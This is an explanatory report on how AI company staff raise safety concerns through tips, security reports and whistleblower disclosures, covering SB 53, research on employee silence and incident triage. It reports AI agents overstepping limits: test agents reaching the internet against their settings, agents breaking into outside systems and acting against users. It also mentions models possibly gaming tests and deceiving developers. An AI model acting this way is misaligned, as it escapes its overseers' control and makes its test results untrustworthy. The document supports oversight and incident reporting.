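# Informal Tips, Internal Security Reports and Whistleblower Disclosures in AI Companies

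## What separates a tip, a report and a disclosure

People who work at AI companies are often the first to see that a model or a test environment has gone wrong, or that the company has told the public something untrue about safety. They can raise the matter in three ways. An informal tip is a concern passed on by word of mouth, chat or private message. It doesn't open a case or require anyone to answer. An internal security report is a written, dated record of a finding and its evidence, filed in a company system where someone must assess it. A whistleblower disclosure is information about wrongdoing or danger given to a recipient that whistleblower law recognises, inside or outside the company. If the disclosure also meets a statute's tests, it is a protected disclosure, and an employer who punishes the person for making it breaks the law.

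Some of that law is now specific to AI. In September 2025 California's governor signed *Senate Bill No. 53* (California Legislature, 2025), or SB 53. It applies to frontier developers, which are companies that have trained, or begun training, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million count as large and have extra duties.

### One finding, written three ways

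In an invented case, an engineer at a large frontier developer in California maintains the servers on which the company tests its models. On a Tuesday morning, the engineer reads the network logs of an overnight test in which forty copies of an unreleased model worked as agents, each able to run commands and use software tools for hours without a person steering it. The test environment should have had no route to the internet. According to the logs, six of the agents fetched pages from public websites between 1:10 and 3:45 a.m., making 212 requests in all. The engineer can't tell what the agents did with the pages, or whether a colleague had allowed the access for a good reason. As far as anyone knows, no customer data has moved and nobody has been harmed.

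The natural first step is a chat message to the manager: "Some of last night's agents seem to have reached the web. Is that expected?" This may be enough, since the manager might know who opened the connection and why. But the manager might also read the message between meetings, mean to ask someone, and forget. The message would still be in the chat archive, but nothing there would mark the question as open.

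Filing a report takes perhaps an hour. The engineer identifies the test run, gives the times and the six agents, attaches the log lines, notes that the settings called for no internet access, and lists what remains unchecked. The system gives the report a number and a date and puts it in the security team's queue. Someone on that team then has to triage it, which means making a first assessment of whether the report is valid, how severe the problem is and who must act. If that person closes the case as harmless, the record shows who closed it and why, and the engineer can dispute the decision.

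An attorney general, a state's chief legal officer, needs an account of the company's conduct. The office can't repair a firewall and has little use for 212 log entries by themselves. Suppose the developer's published safety framework promises that such tests run without internet access, and managers read the engineer's report but left the route open for two more weeks. Under SB 53, a large frontier developer must comply with its own published framework, and California's attorney general can seek a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation if it doesn't. The engineer would therefore allege that the company broke its promise and left the route open for two weeks after managers read the report, with the logs on the six agents as supporting evidence.

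Both the finding and the last of these routes are realistic. OpenAI has acknowledged that an internal team saw disallowed internet access by an agent around 26 May 2026, weeks before OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems in July. *NY AG Seeks Tips From Workers On AI Firms' Unsafe Activity* (Gurrieri, 2026) reports that New York's attorney general, Letitia James, publicly asked AI workers for information about dangerous or potentially unlawful conduct on 17 September 2026. Her office takes the complaints through a secure, confidential portal, according to Mondaq's *What AI Companies Need To Know About NY AG's Whistleblower Push*. Gurrieri's headline calls them "tips", as lawyers and journalists commonly do, but they are disclosures as the term is used here, because they go to a public authority.

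### Record, recipient, response, protection

Four properties separate the forms: what record exists, who receives it, whether anyone must respond, and whether the law protects the sender.

| | Informal tip | Internal security report | Whistleblower disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record | A chat line or somebody's memory | A numbered, dated case with evidence attached | Depends on the channel: a written complaint, a hotline call, sometimes a conversation |
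| Recipient | Anyone the sender trusts | The team that runs the company's reporting system, usually security | A person or office that the law recognises, such as a supervisor or an attorney general |
| Duty to respond | None | Company rules require triage | Depends on the recipient |
| Legal protection | Only if it also qualifies as a protected disclosure | Only if it also qualifies as a protected disclosure | Yes, if the statute's other tests are met |

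In California, an employer can owe the sender more of an answer than a government office does. SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to run an anonymous internal process for certain employees and to give anyone who uses it a monthly update on the investigation. The act puts no such duty on the attorney general. The state's whistleblower hotline refers calls to whichever authority seems appropriate, for review and possible investigation, according to *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the legal research group LawAI.

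### The people involved, and what they can do to each other

A finding normally starts with a researcher or an engineer and goes to a manager, who decides how the team spends its time and may have a launch date to meet. The security team protects the company's systems and triages findings. The legal department works out what the company must tell regulators and customers. Its lawyers represent the company, not the employee who raises a problem, which is why LawAI worries about internal channels run by in-house lawyers. The board of directors oversees the executives. SB 53 requires large developers to share what comes through the anonymous process with officers and directors at least once a quarter, except with any officer or director the employee has accused.

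Two more parties are outside the company. An external evaluator is an organisation that tests a company's models or investigates its incidents. The best-known example is METR, a nonprofit that studies the risk of humans losing control of AI. An evaluator sees what the company agrees to show it. A regulator is a public body with legal powers over the company. California splits this role between the Office of Emergency Services, which receives companies' own incident reports, and the attorney general, who brings cases in court.

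Retaliation means dismissal, demotion or other harm done to a person because of a disclosure. Most disputes are about whether the disclosure was the reason for the harm. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that three former OpenAI employees alleged in October 2026 that the company had fired them for speaking up about safety or working with outside researchers. OpenAI agreed that it had dismissed them but gave a different reason, saying that they had mishandled sensitive information.

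A confidentiality agreement is a contract in which an employee promises to keep the company's information secret. A letter to an attorney general, on its face, breaks that promise, while the engineer's chat message and filed report do not. SB 53 forbids frontier developers to make contracts that stop a covered employee from making the disclosures it protects. A covered employee is one responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, the act's term for a short list of grave events. LawAI notes that the act does not explicitly protect public disclosure, such as posting the logs on social media, even in an emergency.

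### Why the label does not settle the legal status

Legal protection does not rise neatly from tips to reports to disclosures. The clearest evidence is the California Supreme Court's decision in *People ex rel. Garcia-Brower v. Kolla's, Inc* (2023). In April 2014 a bartender at an Orange County nightclub complained to the owner that she had not been paid for her last three shifts. The owner fired her, threatened to report her to the immigration authorities and told her never to come back. A lower court accepted these facts but held that she had made no "disclosure", because the owner already knew about the unpaid wages. The Supreme Court reversed that decision, holding that a complaint to an employer who already knows of the violation can be a protected disclosure. It observed that the terms "report", "inform" and "complain" had been used interchangeably for protected disclosures since the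 original debate on the law in 1984.

So the engineer's two-line message could be legally protected even though it was sent in a chat. California's general whistleblower statute, which FindLaw reproduces, covers information given to a person with authority over the employee, whether or not passing it on is part of the employee's job. That includes the engineer's manager, but probably not a friend on another team. The message's content is a bigger obstacle, because the statute protects employees who have reasonable cause to believe that their information discloses a violation of law. The bartender complained about unpaid wages, which are plainly unlawful, whereas the engineer asked whether some web traffic was expected, and it's not obvious which law the engineer would name.

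A careful report can also go unprotected because of who wrote it. If a contractor instead of an employee had read the overnight logs and written the same report, California's protections would not apply. Yet frontier companies often hire contractors for red-teaming (attacking a model on purpose to find its weaknesses) and safety evaluations, as LawAI points out. A contractor who works full-time for one company on a long contract might persuade a court to treat the arrangement as employment, but that is uncertain. Lawmakers excluded contractors deliberately, and a California Assembly committee analysis lists their removal among the changes made to the bill. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which the governor commissioned before the act, presents an argument for narrow coverage. It says that protecting contractors and third parties brings more accountability, but that developers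 may then have to build additional channels and legal frameworks. That is a real burden, but narrow coverage leaves out contractors, who may be the ones reading the logs.

Employees can also go unprotected. A covered employee may use the SB 53 anonymous process on a good-faith belief alone, but the act bans retaliation only if the employee had reasonable cause for that belief. LawAI points out that someone can therefore use the channel as intended, lose their anonymity, face retaliation, and have no claim under that section.

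### One finding can take all three forms

The engineer might send the chat message on Tuesday, file the report on Thursday when no answer has come, and write to the attorney general a month later. Many real cases have also moved from inside the organisation to outside it. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) covers 30 whistleblowers in 15 industries, in cases from 1978 to 2020. Half first took the matter to someone inside the organisation. By their last attempt, more than 80% had gone to someone outside. Between 57% and 67% suffered retaliation (the facts of some cases are unknown).

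Beri and Baker drew their cases from public lists of notable whistleblowers, so everyone in the sample became well known and succeeded in getting the information out. An engineer whose manager promptly closes the internet route never appears on such a list. The true share of concerns that end inside the company must be far higher than in the sample, but nobody knows how high. The evidence for the drift outward is stronger, because an earlier study without the bias towards famous cases found the same pattern.

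The forms also don't always come one after another. SB 53 recognises several recipients for a covered employee's disclosure, including two inside the company, who are a person with authority over the employee and another covered employee with authority to investigate or correct the problem. If the engineer and the security lead who receives the report are both covered employees, the same document may be both an internal security report and a whistleblower disclosure, even if nobody has contacted the government. Whether it is also a protected disclosure depends on what it contains and what the engineer had reason to believe.

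### When a danger fits no category

Security teams generally agree that a flaw is a defect in a piece of software that an attacker could exploit. It has an owner, a severity rating and, ideally, a patch. The engineer's finding may have none of these. There may have been no attacker and no defective software, only a network rule that a colleague had left too loose. The rule takes five minutes to fix. It is more worrying that six agents with a hard task went through a gap that nobody had told them to use. A form that requires the affected software version has no place to record this behavior.

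The law has a similar gap. LawAI observes that novel AI risks often break no clear law, and California's general statute protects only reports of violations. SB 53 goes further and lets covered employees report a danger that breaks no law, but only if the danger comes from a "catastrophic risk", which roughly means more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The critical safety incidents that developers must report to the state are just as grave. They include loss of control of a model that causes death or injury, and a model deceiving its developer in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. They do not include agents reading web pages at two in the morning, even if that is a bad sign.

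This is why the engineer's legal position in the invented case depends so much on how the company worded its published framework. If the company promised in it to keep such tests off the internet, the logs are evidence of a violation, and LawAI reads SB 53 as protecting any employee who reports a violation of the law, whether or not they are a "covered employee". If the framework is vague about internet access, the same logs may not show a violation, which gives a cautious company a reason to promise little.

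A bill in Congress, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would narrow the gap. It would protect employees and independent contractors who report, among other things, that a company failed to respond appropriately to a specific danger that AI may pose to public safety. They would not have to show that the danger itself broke a law. Senator Chuck Grassley, who introduced the bill in May 2025, tried to get the Senate to pass it quickly by unanimous consent in late September 2026. It was still pending on 5 November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

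## Informal tips inside the company

Before filing anything, the engineer in the invented case has to decide whether the overnight web traffic is worth mentioning, and if so, to whom and in what words. If the engineer says nothing, nobody else will know there was a concern. Anyone the engineer does tell has to work out what the remark means and then act on it, pass it on or do what is easiest and forget it.

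### What a quick word can do

The engineer's question takes a few seconds to type. If a colleague opened the connection on Monday for a browsing test and forgot about it, they can close it before the next run. The engineer doesn't have to spend an hour writing a report, nobody has to triage it, and no case is opened against anyone. Asking informally is probably the right response to most oddities in a log, because most have an ordinary explanation.

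Informal contact can also help when a formal report has stalled. In September 2026, researchers at the Objective-See Foundation, a security nonprofit, told OpenAI about a flaw that could expose a ChatGPT user's entire chat history on a compromised device. They submitted their report through the company's bug bounty program, which rewards people for reporting flaws, and it stalled there. It reached the right engineers only after one of the researchers, Patrick Wardle, contacted friends at the company and its chief information security officer, according to DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn't Doing Enough About Security*, a reprint of a New York Times investigation. This worked because Wardle knew whom to contact, which a new hire often doesn't.

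### How a warning shrinks on the way up

In the chat message to the manager, the engineer wrote only that some agents "seem to have reached the web" and asked whether that was expected, leaving out the number of requests, the times and the test's settings. "Seem" and the question mark make the message polite, but a busy manager could take it for a routine question about settings. If the manager mentions it to a director, the manager may say only "there was a network thing last night, we're looking at it." Nobody has lied, but the director now has no numbers or times and wrongly believes that someone is working on the problem.

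Psychologists have studied this softening for decades. They call the general reluctance to pass on bad news the "mum effect", a term that goes back to work by Rosen and Tesser in 1970. Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003), in *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*, review the research and attribute the effect to the discomfort of delivering bad news. Rank seems to make it worse, as several studies from the 1960s and 1970s found that subordinates play down the negative parts of what they tell their superiors. People who hope for promotion or don't trust their boss appear to do this most, although Milliken and colleagues call the evidence on that point inconsistent. A warning that passes through three or four managers could therefore become a little weaker at each step.

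### Why people say nothing

Milliken and colleagues also ran their own study, interviewing 40 full-time employees for 25 to 45 minutes each. The interviewees were recruited from part-time MBA classes at a large urban university and worked in finance, consulting, advertising, pharmaceuticals and other industries. Thirty-four said they had at least once felt unable to tell a boss about an issue they thought important. Only about half felt generally comfortable speaking up. Roughly another quarter could speak up only with certain people or on certain subjects, and most of these would discuss a specific task or project but not how the organisation was run. The engineer would therefore find it fairly easy to bring up the open network route, but much harder to say that the launch schedule leaves nobody time to check the routes.

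The interviewees gave these reasons for their silence, and most gave more than one:

| Reason | Share of the 40 |
|---|---|
| Own inexperience, short tenure or low rank | 32.5% |
| Others would see them as a troublemaker or complainer | 30% |
| A structure or culture closed to upward communication | 30% |
| Damage to working relationships | 27.5% |
| Speaking up would change nothing | 25% |
| Punishment, such as losing a job or a promotion | 22.5% |
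| Harm or embarrassment to someone else | 20% |
| An unsupportive or unapproachable boss | 20% |

Laws against retaliation deal with dismissals and demotions, but they can do little about informal punishment, such as when a colleague stops sharing information with the person who gave the tip or a team starts to find that person difficult.

The interviews are better evidence of why people keep quiet than of how often they do. The sample is small, and the volunteers knew that the interviews would be about speaking up. The figure of 34 out of 40 doesn't show how often people hide serious problems, because it includes anyone who had kept quiet even once, and the issues included pay and a co-worker who went to the opera for three hours.

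Other surveys also suggest that futility keeps employees silent at least as much as fear does. TalentLMS's *Do Employees Feel Protected at Work* (2026) covered 1,000 US employees, a quarter of whom had not reported misconduct they witnessed or experienced. The main reasons for silence were a belief that reporting would make no difference (56%) and fear of retaliation (36%). TalentLMS sells compliance training, so it has an interest in finding a problem, but the order of the two reasons doesn't help its sales. NYU Stern's *Why Employees Often Don't Speak Up* describes a laboratory experiment and two surveys in which Morrison, See and Pan found that a sense of powerlessness plays a key role in employees' silence. A company that wants tips therefore has to let staff know what came of earlier ones.

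People can also hold back without feeling afraid. *Implicit Voice Theories* (Detert and Edmondson, 2011) reports four studies of beliefs about speaking up that employees take for granted. In the first study, which used interviews at a large corporation, employees were reluctant to voice even suggestions that would have helped the company. The paper's explanation, as quoted in Ragan's *5 reasons employees keep their mouths shut*, is that "voice seems risky because it seems wrong or out of place."

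Detert and Edmondson identified five such beliefs, listed in the From the pages blog post *Implicit voice theories* (2012), and any of them could stop the engineer. The manager may have designed the test environment and take criticism of it personally. The engineer can't yet explain what the agents did with the pages, and many people believe they need solid data or a solution before they speak up. Going straight to the security team would bypass the boss, while raising it in a meeting might embarrass the boss in front of others. The last belief is that speaking up harms a career. *Context, Implicit Theories, and Silence Motives*, a later manuscript, cites a proposal that such beliefs stem from early socialisation. If so, even a manager who has never punished anyone has to work against them. The demand for solid data is especially harmful here because an early warning usually comes before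 the data do.

### What AI company staff say about their own silence

Evidence from AI companies is much thinner. *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reports a survey by Movchan Agency in which 82% of AI workers said they had kept quiet about a concern in an internal meeting because speaking felt professionally risky. Asked why, 42% said they feared an industry blacklist and 40% feared losing equity, the company shares that make up much of the pay at some AI firms. The question covered concerns about capability and accuracy as well as safety, so the 82% may include workers who only kept quiet about an exaggerated product demo. The answers about equity are more useful, since very little of the older research covers people who could lose a large sum by leaving early.

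*Call on AI Companies: Publish Your Whistleblowing Policies*, a campaign post based on interviews with current and former insiders at frontier companies, concludes that many don't know, understand or trust the reporting routes their companies offer. One insider felt uncomfortable even asking what the procedures were. Another expected "subtle, indirect consequences" rather than dismissal for using an official channel, a fear close to that of the MBA students. People who agree to talk to campaigners may well be more distrustful than their colleagues, and the post doesn't give a percentage for "many".

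A better answer may come from an anonymous survey designed by Coventry University and AIWI, a nonprofit that works to protect AI employees. The survey is for staff of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta, and has questions about barriers to speaking up and the available channels. AIWI plans to publish a report on the results. It advises people to answer on a personal device and a private network.

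Executives may overestimate how willing employees are to speak up. HRreview's *Employees ‘stay silent’ over harmful AI errors at work* describes a survey of 2,400 executives and employees about workplace AI tools, in which 90% of executives believed employees were comfortable raising concerns about AI. Most respondents used AI rather than built it, but a manager at a frontier company could easily make the same mistake, because it is hard to see who is keeping quiet.

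### Group chats and appeals to executives in 2026

AI workers talk about danger, often with each other. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned publicly and accused OpenAI and Anthropic of "gambling with our lives". "It's what we've all been saying," an Anthropic employee wrote in a staff group chat seen by the New York Times and quoted in Isaac and Conger's *Doomsday conversations snowball at AI firms as workers urge caution*. The Irish Times version of their report describes researchers at OpenAI, Meta and Google talking in office messaging channels, in encrypted chats and at private dinners. Some joked that they had lost count of the private safety chats they belonged to.

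Similarly, in a small interview study by Milliken and colleagues, 26 of the 34 interviewees who had kept quiet said that colleagues knew about the same issue and were also uncomfortable raising it. A concern can be widely known among staff even though nobody has reported it to someone who must act on it. In a group chat, each member may also assume that somebody else has already told the security team.

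Six people told the Times that in September some employees were urging senior executives to pause development until better safeguards existed. That same week OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told an employee meeting that the company was willing to slow down alongside its rivals, and Anthropic's Dario Amodei published an essay calling for a slower pace. It's impossible to say how much the private appeals contributed to these statements, since both men were also facing an international argument over Coxon's resignation and the July break-in. Talking to executives was a sensible way to raise concerns about the speed of a whole industry, which a security team can't triage, but it would be a poor way to report 212 web requests.

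It is also unclear how much an internal discussion at Google DeepMind achieved. Dozens of staff used an internal messaging platform to discuss a clause in British contracts that barred them for life from criticising the company, and some posted an emoji reading "1984". On 30 October an executive told staff that Google would not enforce the clause against people who leave, according to IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism*. Andreas Kirsch, a scientist who had recently quit, said that he had raised the clause in a formal protected disclosure in September and nothing had changed. The discussion may have persuaded Google after the formal disclosure failed, but Kirsch had also posted the clause publicly on 21 October, the day another former employee criticised it on the BBC, and the publicity may have had more influence.

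### Turning a conversation into a record

Suppose the engineer had raised the web traffic in the corridor, and the manager had answered, "Probably the network team. I'll ask." By Friday the two of them might honestly remember different conversations. A short message on the same morning prevents this:

"Thanks for talking just now (Tuesday, 10:15). I mentioned that six agents in last night's test fetched public web pages between 1:10 and 3:45 a.m., although the settings don't allow internet access. You said you'd ask the network team whether someone opened the route. I'll check back on Thursday morning."

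The message records what the engineer said, to whom and when, and what the manager agreed to do, without accusing anyone. The manager can also correct it, perhaps by explaining that they had a different test in mind. It's still an informal tip, but if there is no answer by Thursday, the engineer can attach the message to a report as evidence that the manager knew on Tuesday. That date could matter a great deal in the later letter to the attorney general.

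Written tips leave a record, even if the people who received them would rather forget them. Months before OpenAI's agents broke out of their test environments, two employees emailed executives to say that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. According to DT Next, the executives replied that the tests had to move quickly so that the models could come out on time. If the employees had raised the concern only in conversation, the Times would have had only their word for it. An OpenAI spokesman said that the company takes any security reports or concerns seriously.

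Disappearing messages may protect the sender's privacy, but they also delete the sender's proof. They can also look suspicious. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* reports that OpenAI's security officers found them on phones belonging to some of the three researchers in the disputed dismissals. Forwarding the record to a private email account may breach the engineer's confidentiality agreement. The safest place for an ordinary follow-up is the company's own mail or chat system.

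### The case against writing everything down

Records are useful, but requiring one for every doubt would probably make employees less willing to speak up. A chemist at a biotechnology firm told Milliken and colleagues that managers "would take mental notes and you couldn't really express yourself." Written notes with a name and a date would presumably inhibit people more. If engineers know that every "does this look odd to you?" will be permanently recorded, they have a reason to wait until they are certain. People trying to understand a strange log also need to guess aloud, and many of their guesses will be wrong.

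The direct evidence for this is weak, since it is only one remark in a study that was not designed to test record-keeping. Still, the remark fits the wider finding that people fear for their reputations, and a company loses little by allowing informal talk. The argument is much less convincing from a manager who would prefer that no record existed.

It is reasonable for the engineer to start putting things in writing once the answer depends on someone doing something later. If the manager explains on the spot who opened the connection and why, there may be nothing to write down. If the manager says "I'll ask," the engineer should record that promise in a message with a date. If the manager asks around and nobody can explain how six agents reached the web, the engineer should move from informal conversation to filing a report.

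## The documented security report and how it is processed

The engineer's chat message went to a manager who knew the test and could ask what "seem to have reached the web" meant. A filed report goes to a stranger who may never have worked on these servers, may have dozens of other reports waiting, and may open it at midnight, when the engineer is asleep. If the report leaves out the name of the test run, the case would then have to wait until the engineer could supply it in the morning.

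### What goes into a usable report

Anthropic publishes a good example of what a basic security report should contain. Its Project Glasswing program uses Claude models to find flaws in open-source software (software whose code anyone can read and reuse). Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) lists what each record of a flaw contains, including the exact version and location of the faulty code, the time of discovery, a technical description, steps to reproduce the flaw and a severity rating.

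For *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and consulted 49 experts. Developers said they need to know the model, its version, the product through which it was used and the user's location, but most forms collect only the model's name. For agents, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, also want activity logs, information about the tools the agent could use, and its chain of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it acts.

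For the invented finding, the engineer's report on Thursday morning might look like this:

| Part of the report | The engineer's entry |
|---|---|
| Title | Six test agents reached the public internet despite no-internet settings |
| When and where | Tuesday, 1:10 to 3:45 a.m. Overnight agent test, server group B, unreleased model, build 12, 40 agents running |
| Observed | Six agents (numbers attached) made 212 requests to public websites and received pages. The test's settings specify no internet access. |
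| Evidence | Network log and settings file, copied to the security team's evidence folder on Thursday at 9:20 a.m., with a hash of each file. The agents' transcripts are still on the test server, which will delete them next Tuesday. |
| How to reproduce | Request any public web page from a test machine in group B. I did this once, on Thursday at 9:05 a.m., and the page loaded. I have not rerun the agents. |
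| Inferred, not seen | A network rule is probably too loose. I don't know whether someone allowed the access, or what the agents did with the pages. |
| Possible harm | Agents could send data out or interfere with outside systems. If they looked up answers, the test scores are wrong. I have seen no sign of either. |
| Proposed severity | High, because the route is still open and the next test starts at 11 tonight |
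| Action requested | Close the route before 11 p.m., save the transcripts, check earlier runs |
| Owner | None yet. I suggest the on-call engineer for test infrastructure. My manager has known since Tuesday (message attached). |

A hash is a short code calculated from a file's contents. If anyone changes a single character of the log, its hash no longer matches, so the engineer can show months later that nobody has edited the log. For the same reason, Anthropic publishes a hash of each Glasswing finding before it releases the details. The transcripts are the most urgent item in the table. The network log shows which pages the agents fetched, but only the transcripts might show why.

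Anthropic's experience is a good argument for including the row for inferences. In July 2026 the company reported on three incidents in which its models affected outside parties during hacking exercises. According to *Deviant Machines* (2026), a paper on AI agents that act outside their limits, Anthropic at first blamed its own operations and the software connecting the models to their tools more than the models themselves. One reason it gave was that the models had stated that they were in a simulation. In September it concluded that this reasoning was biased. It changed its explanation of why the agents had acted, but not its account of what they had done. *Deviant Machines* therefore grades the two separately, with high confidence that the agents acted and medium confidence in the cause. An engineer who writes "the agents escaped" combines an action with an explanation, and may have to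 withdraw the whole sentence when only one part was wrong.

### Triage and the severity rating

*Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025) is the current guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency. It is voluntary for companies. It replaced a 2012 handbook on handling incidents because NIST decided that the details now change too often and vary too much for a single document. Each company therefore has to write its own procedures.

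NIST defines an event as any observable occurrence on a computer system, and an incident as something more serious, such as a violation of security policy. The 212 requests are events, and they are also an incident if the no-internet setting was a security rule and nobody with the authority to waive it had done so. The person doing triage should therefore first repeat the engineer's web request and ask the network team whether anyone had opened the route on purpose. If they confirm an incident, they then estimate how severe it is and how fast the company must respond.

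Nelson and colleagues advise against handling incidents in order of arrival, but they don't prescribe severity levels. Anthropic's Glasswing pages use a common four-step scale of critical, high, medium and low, which rates impact and comes with no deadlines. A company has to attach those itself. The invented developer's policy might say:

| Rating | Who gets the alert | How fast |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | On-call responder, head of security and an executive | By phone within 15 minutes, day or night |
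| High | On-call responder and the team that runs the system | Within one hour |
| Medium | The team that runs the system | By the end of the next working day |
| Low | Nobody in particular; the security team reviews these together | Within a week |

If the rating is high, a responder hears about the open route on Thursday morning and has half a day to close it before the next test. If it's medium, the infrastructure team may not look until Friday afternoon, after another forty agents have had the same access overnight.

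People will disagree about a severity rating because so much depends on it. The Glasswing ledger allows for three ratings of the same flaw, from Claude, an outside security firm and the software's maintainers. *Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026) cites an analysis in which Claude rated 91.5% of findings critical or high, while maintainers rated 51.3% that way. These figures are second-hand, but reporters of every kind have a reason to rate high, because high ratings get attention. If everyone does this, the label no longer separates serious flaws from minor ones. The engineer's entry is more useful than a bare "high" because it gives a reason that the triager can check.

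### From assignment to closure

After triage the case needs an owner. Nelson and colleagues suggest naming an incident lead, and recommend tracking each assigned action with its status and expected time frame. If the lead can't postpone the 11 p.m. test, they have to escalate the case to someone who can. (NIST calls this "elevation" and uses "escalation" for adding resources or changing time frames, so company policies may use either word.)

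Containment means keeping the incident from spreading. Here the engineer's company should close the route, a five-minute change to a network rule, because there are forty agents and nobody knows which websites they might interfere with. Responders might learn what the agents were trying to do if they left the route open and watched. Security teams sometimes do this with human intruders, but NIST warns that the delay can be dangerous and that responders should talk to the legal department first. The company should also save the transcripts. When OpenAI took a compromised internal server offline on 5 July, it preserved the storage and revoked the agents' credentials.

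The lead also has to find out how big the incident was. Six agents got out on Tuesday, but the rule may have been too loose for a month. NIST warns that a superficial search can let an incident continue unnoticed elsewhere.

The next step is root-cause review, which can easily stop too early. The misconfigured network explains how the agents could reach the web, but not why six of them did and 34 didn't. Ezell and colleagues sort the causes of agent incidents into three kinds. System factors come from how the developer built the agent, such as training that rewarded finishing the task by any means. Contextual factors are the conditions of the particular run, such as the open route or a task that the agents couldn't finish offline. Cognitive errors are failures in the agent's processing, such as misreading its instructions about internet access. One incident can have causes of all three kinds,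 each with a different remedy, and the network team can fix only the open route.

NIST recommends ending with an after-action report that documents the incident, the response and the lessons. Before closing the engineer's case, the lead should repeat the web request from group B and see it fail, to confirm that the route is closed. Investigating the agents' behavior may take much longer, so it should have its own linked case and owner. Otherwise, marking the first case "fixed" will make both problems look resolved.

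### Four documents for four teams

Part of the difficulty is that one night's logs can produce four different documents:

| Document | What it tells the reader | In the invented case | Usual reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability report | A weakness that someone could exploit | Test machines in group B can reach the internet | The team that maintains the system |
| Incident report | What happened and what needs doing now | Six agents made 212 web requests on Tuesday | Incident responders |
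| Model evaluation result | What a model can do, or tends to do, under test | Six of 40 agents used access that the settings ruled out | Researchers who test and train the model |
| Risk assessment | How likely a harm is, how bad, and whether to accept it | Whether agents like these may run overnight unsupervised | Executives who approve launches |

Companies often build a separate channel for each kind of report. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* covers flaws that the company finds in other people's software, while a different policy generally covers reports that outside researchers send to Anthropic. Longpre and colleagues found that developers often have two or three email addresses for different kinds of report, and that even experienced researchers struggle to choose between them. An employee can ask a colleague but can still pick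 the wrong channel. If the engineer files only a vulnerability report, the network team will fix the rule, close the case and have no reason to tell the researchers, who may go on trusting test scores from agents that could look up the answers.

Sometimes one event should be documented separately for security and for alignment, because the people who secure a network and the people who study a model's motives need different evidence and work at different speeds. For example, an event at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, led to both a numbered security incident report and a paper, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), about the conduct of the Anthropic model involved. The two groups still need to know about each other's case.

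### Why misbehavior fits security categories badly

NIST's definition of an incident covers the engineer's finding, since a violation of security policy is enough. But all seven examples of incidents in the guidance begin with an attacker. The factors it suggests for judging risk are also suited mainly to attacks. They include how critical the affected system is, what stopped working, what happened to data, how easily the organisation can recover, and who the attacker is. By these measures the finding is minor, because a test server isn't critical, nothing stopped working and no data is known to have leaked.

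NIST's factors don't cover whether the model would do the same thing again somewhere more dangerous, which is what a safety researcher would most want to know. If training taught the model to treat a missing permission as an obstacle, closing the route it used doesn't remove that tendency, and the model will still have it in every other system where the company runs it. NIST offers its factors only as examples, so a company can add one for this if it thinks to.

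OpenAI concluded that the July break-in by its agents was as much a failure of alignment (getting models to pursue what their developers intend) as of security. In August, it was still reviewing how it handles alignment incidents in training and testing. This review was separate from its security response.

FLARE-AI, the reporting system that Longpre and colleagues built after their survey, is one of several proposals for closing this gap. It accepts any "flaw", defined broadly enough to include behavior that allows a violation of an unwritten safety policy. Its first questions are whether the flaw has already caused harm and whether someone with bad intent could use it. (Another question covers child sexual abuse material, which the form directs elsewhere because even possessing the evidence may be a crime.) The engineer would answer no to the question about harm and, for the agents' behavior,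 probably no to the one about bad intent. That would make the finding a hazard, meaning a set of conditions that may lead to an incident, and the form would skip the questions about attackers. The form has only six required fields, whereas existing systems have between seven and 53 fields in total. A company could borrow the opening questions for an internal form in an afternoon, although FLARE-AI is meant mainly for outsiders who find flaws in released products, and nobody has yet measured whether it leads to more or better reports.

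METR wants companies to keep a systematic log of agent misbehavior and investigate the worst cases in depth, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Investigators would examine which safeguards were active, how the agent's reasoning developed, whether it tried to deceive people or worked with other copies of itself, and whether particular training runs had reinforced the behavior. METR accepts that an investigation could take weeks or months. It documented 44 incidents in May 2026 in which agents from major developers deliberately acted against their users' intentions.

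*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) recommends that companies' risk reports also list incidents of concerning behavior that caused no serious harm, with a deliberately low threshold for inclusion. The incident with the engineer's six agents would clearly qualify. The drawback is that a low threshold leaves more incidents for someone to read.

### More findings than people to check them

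The best public figures on overloaded triage come from Project Glasswing. They concern flaws that AI found in open-source software, not misbehavior by Anthropic's models. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports that Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security firm VulnCheck, reviewed Anthropic's public ledger and counted 5,276 flaws after setting aside duplicates and withdrawn entries. The ledger marked 217 as fixed. Another 4,866 had been sent to maintainers, and 193 had not yet been sent. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) adds that between 8 September and 2 November the project's total findings, most of them unchecked, grew by 11,813, while the number marked fixed grew by 15.

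The figure of 217 understates the repair work. Anthropic (2026) counts 629 patched flaws out of 5,087 reported, including patches from maintainers who never replied to the report. Even by Anthropic's count, only about one reported flaw in eight has a known patch. Neither source is neutral, since VulnCheck sells vulnerability data and Anthropic sells the models.

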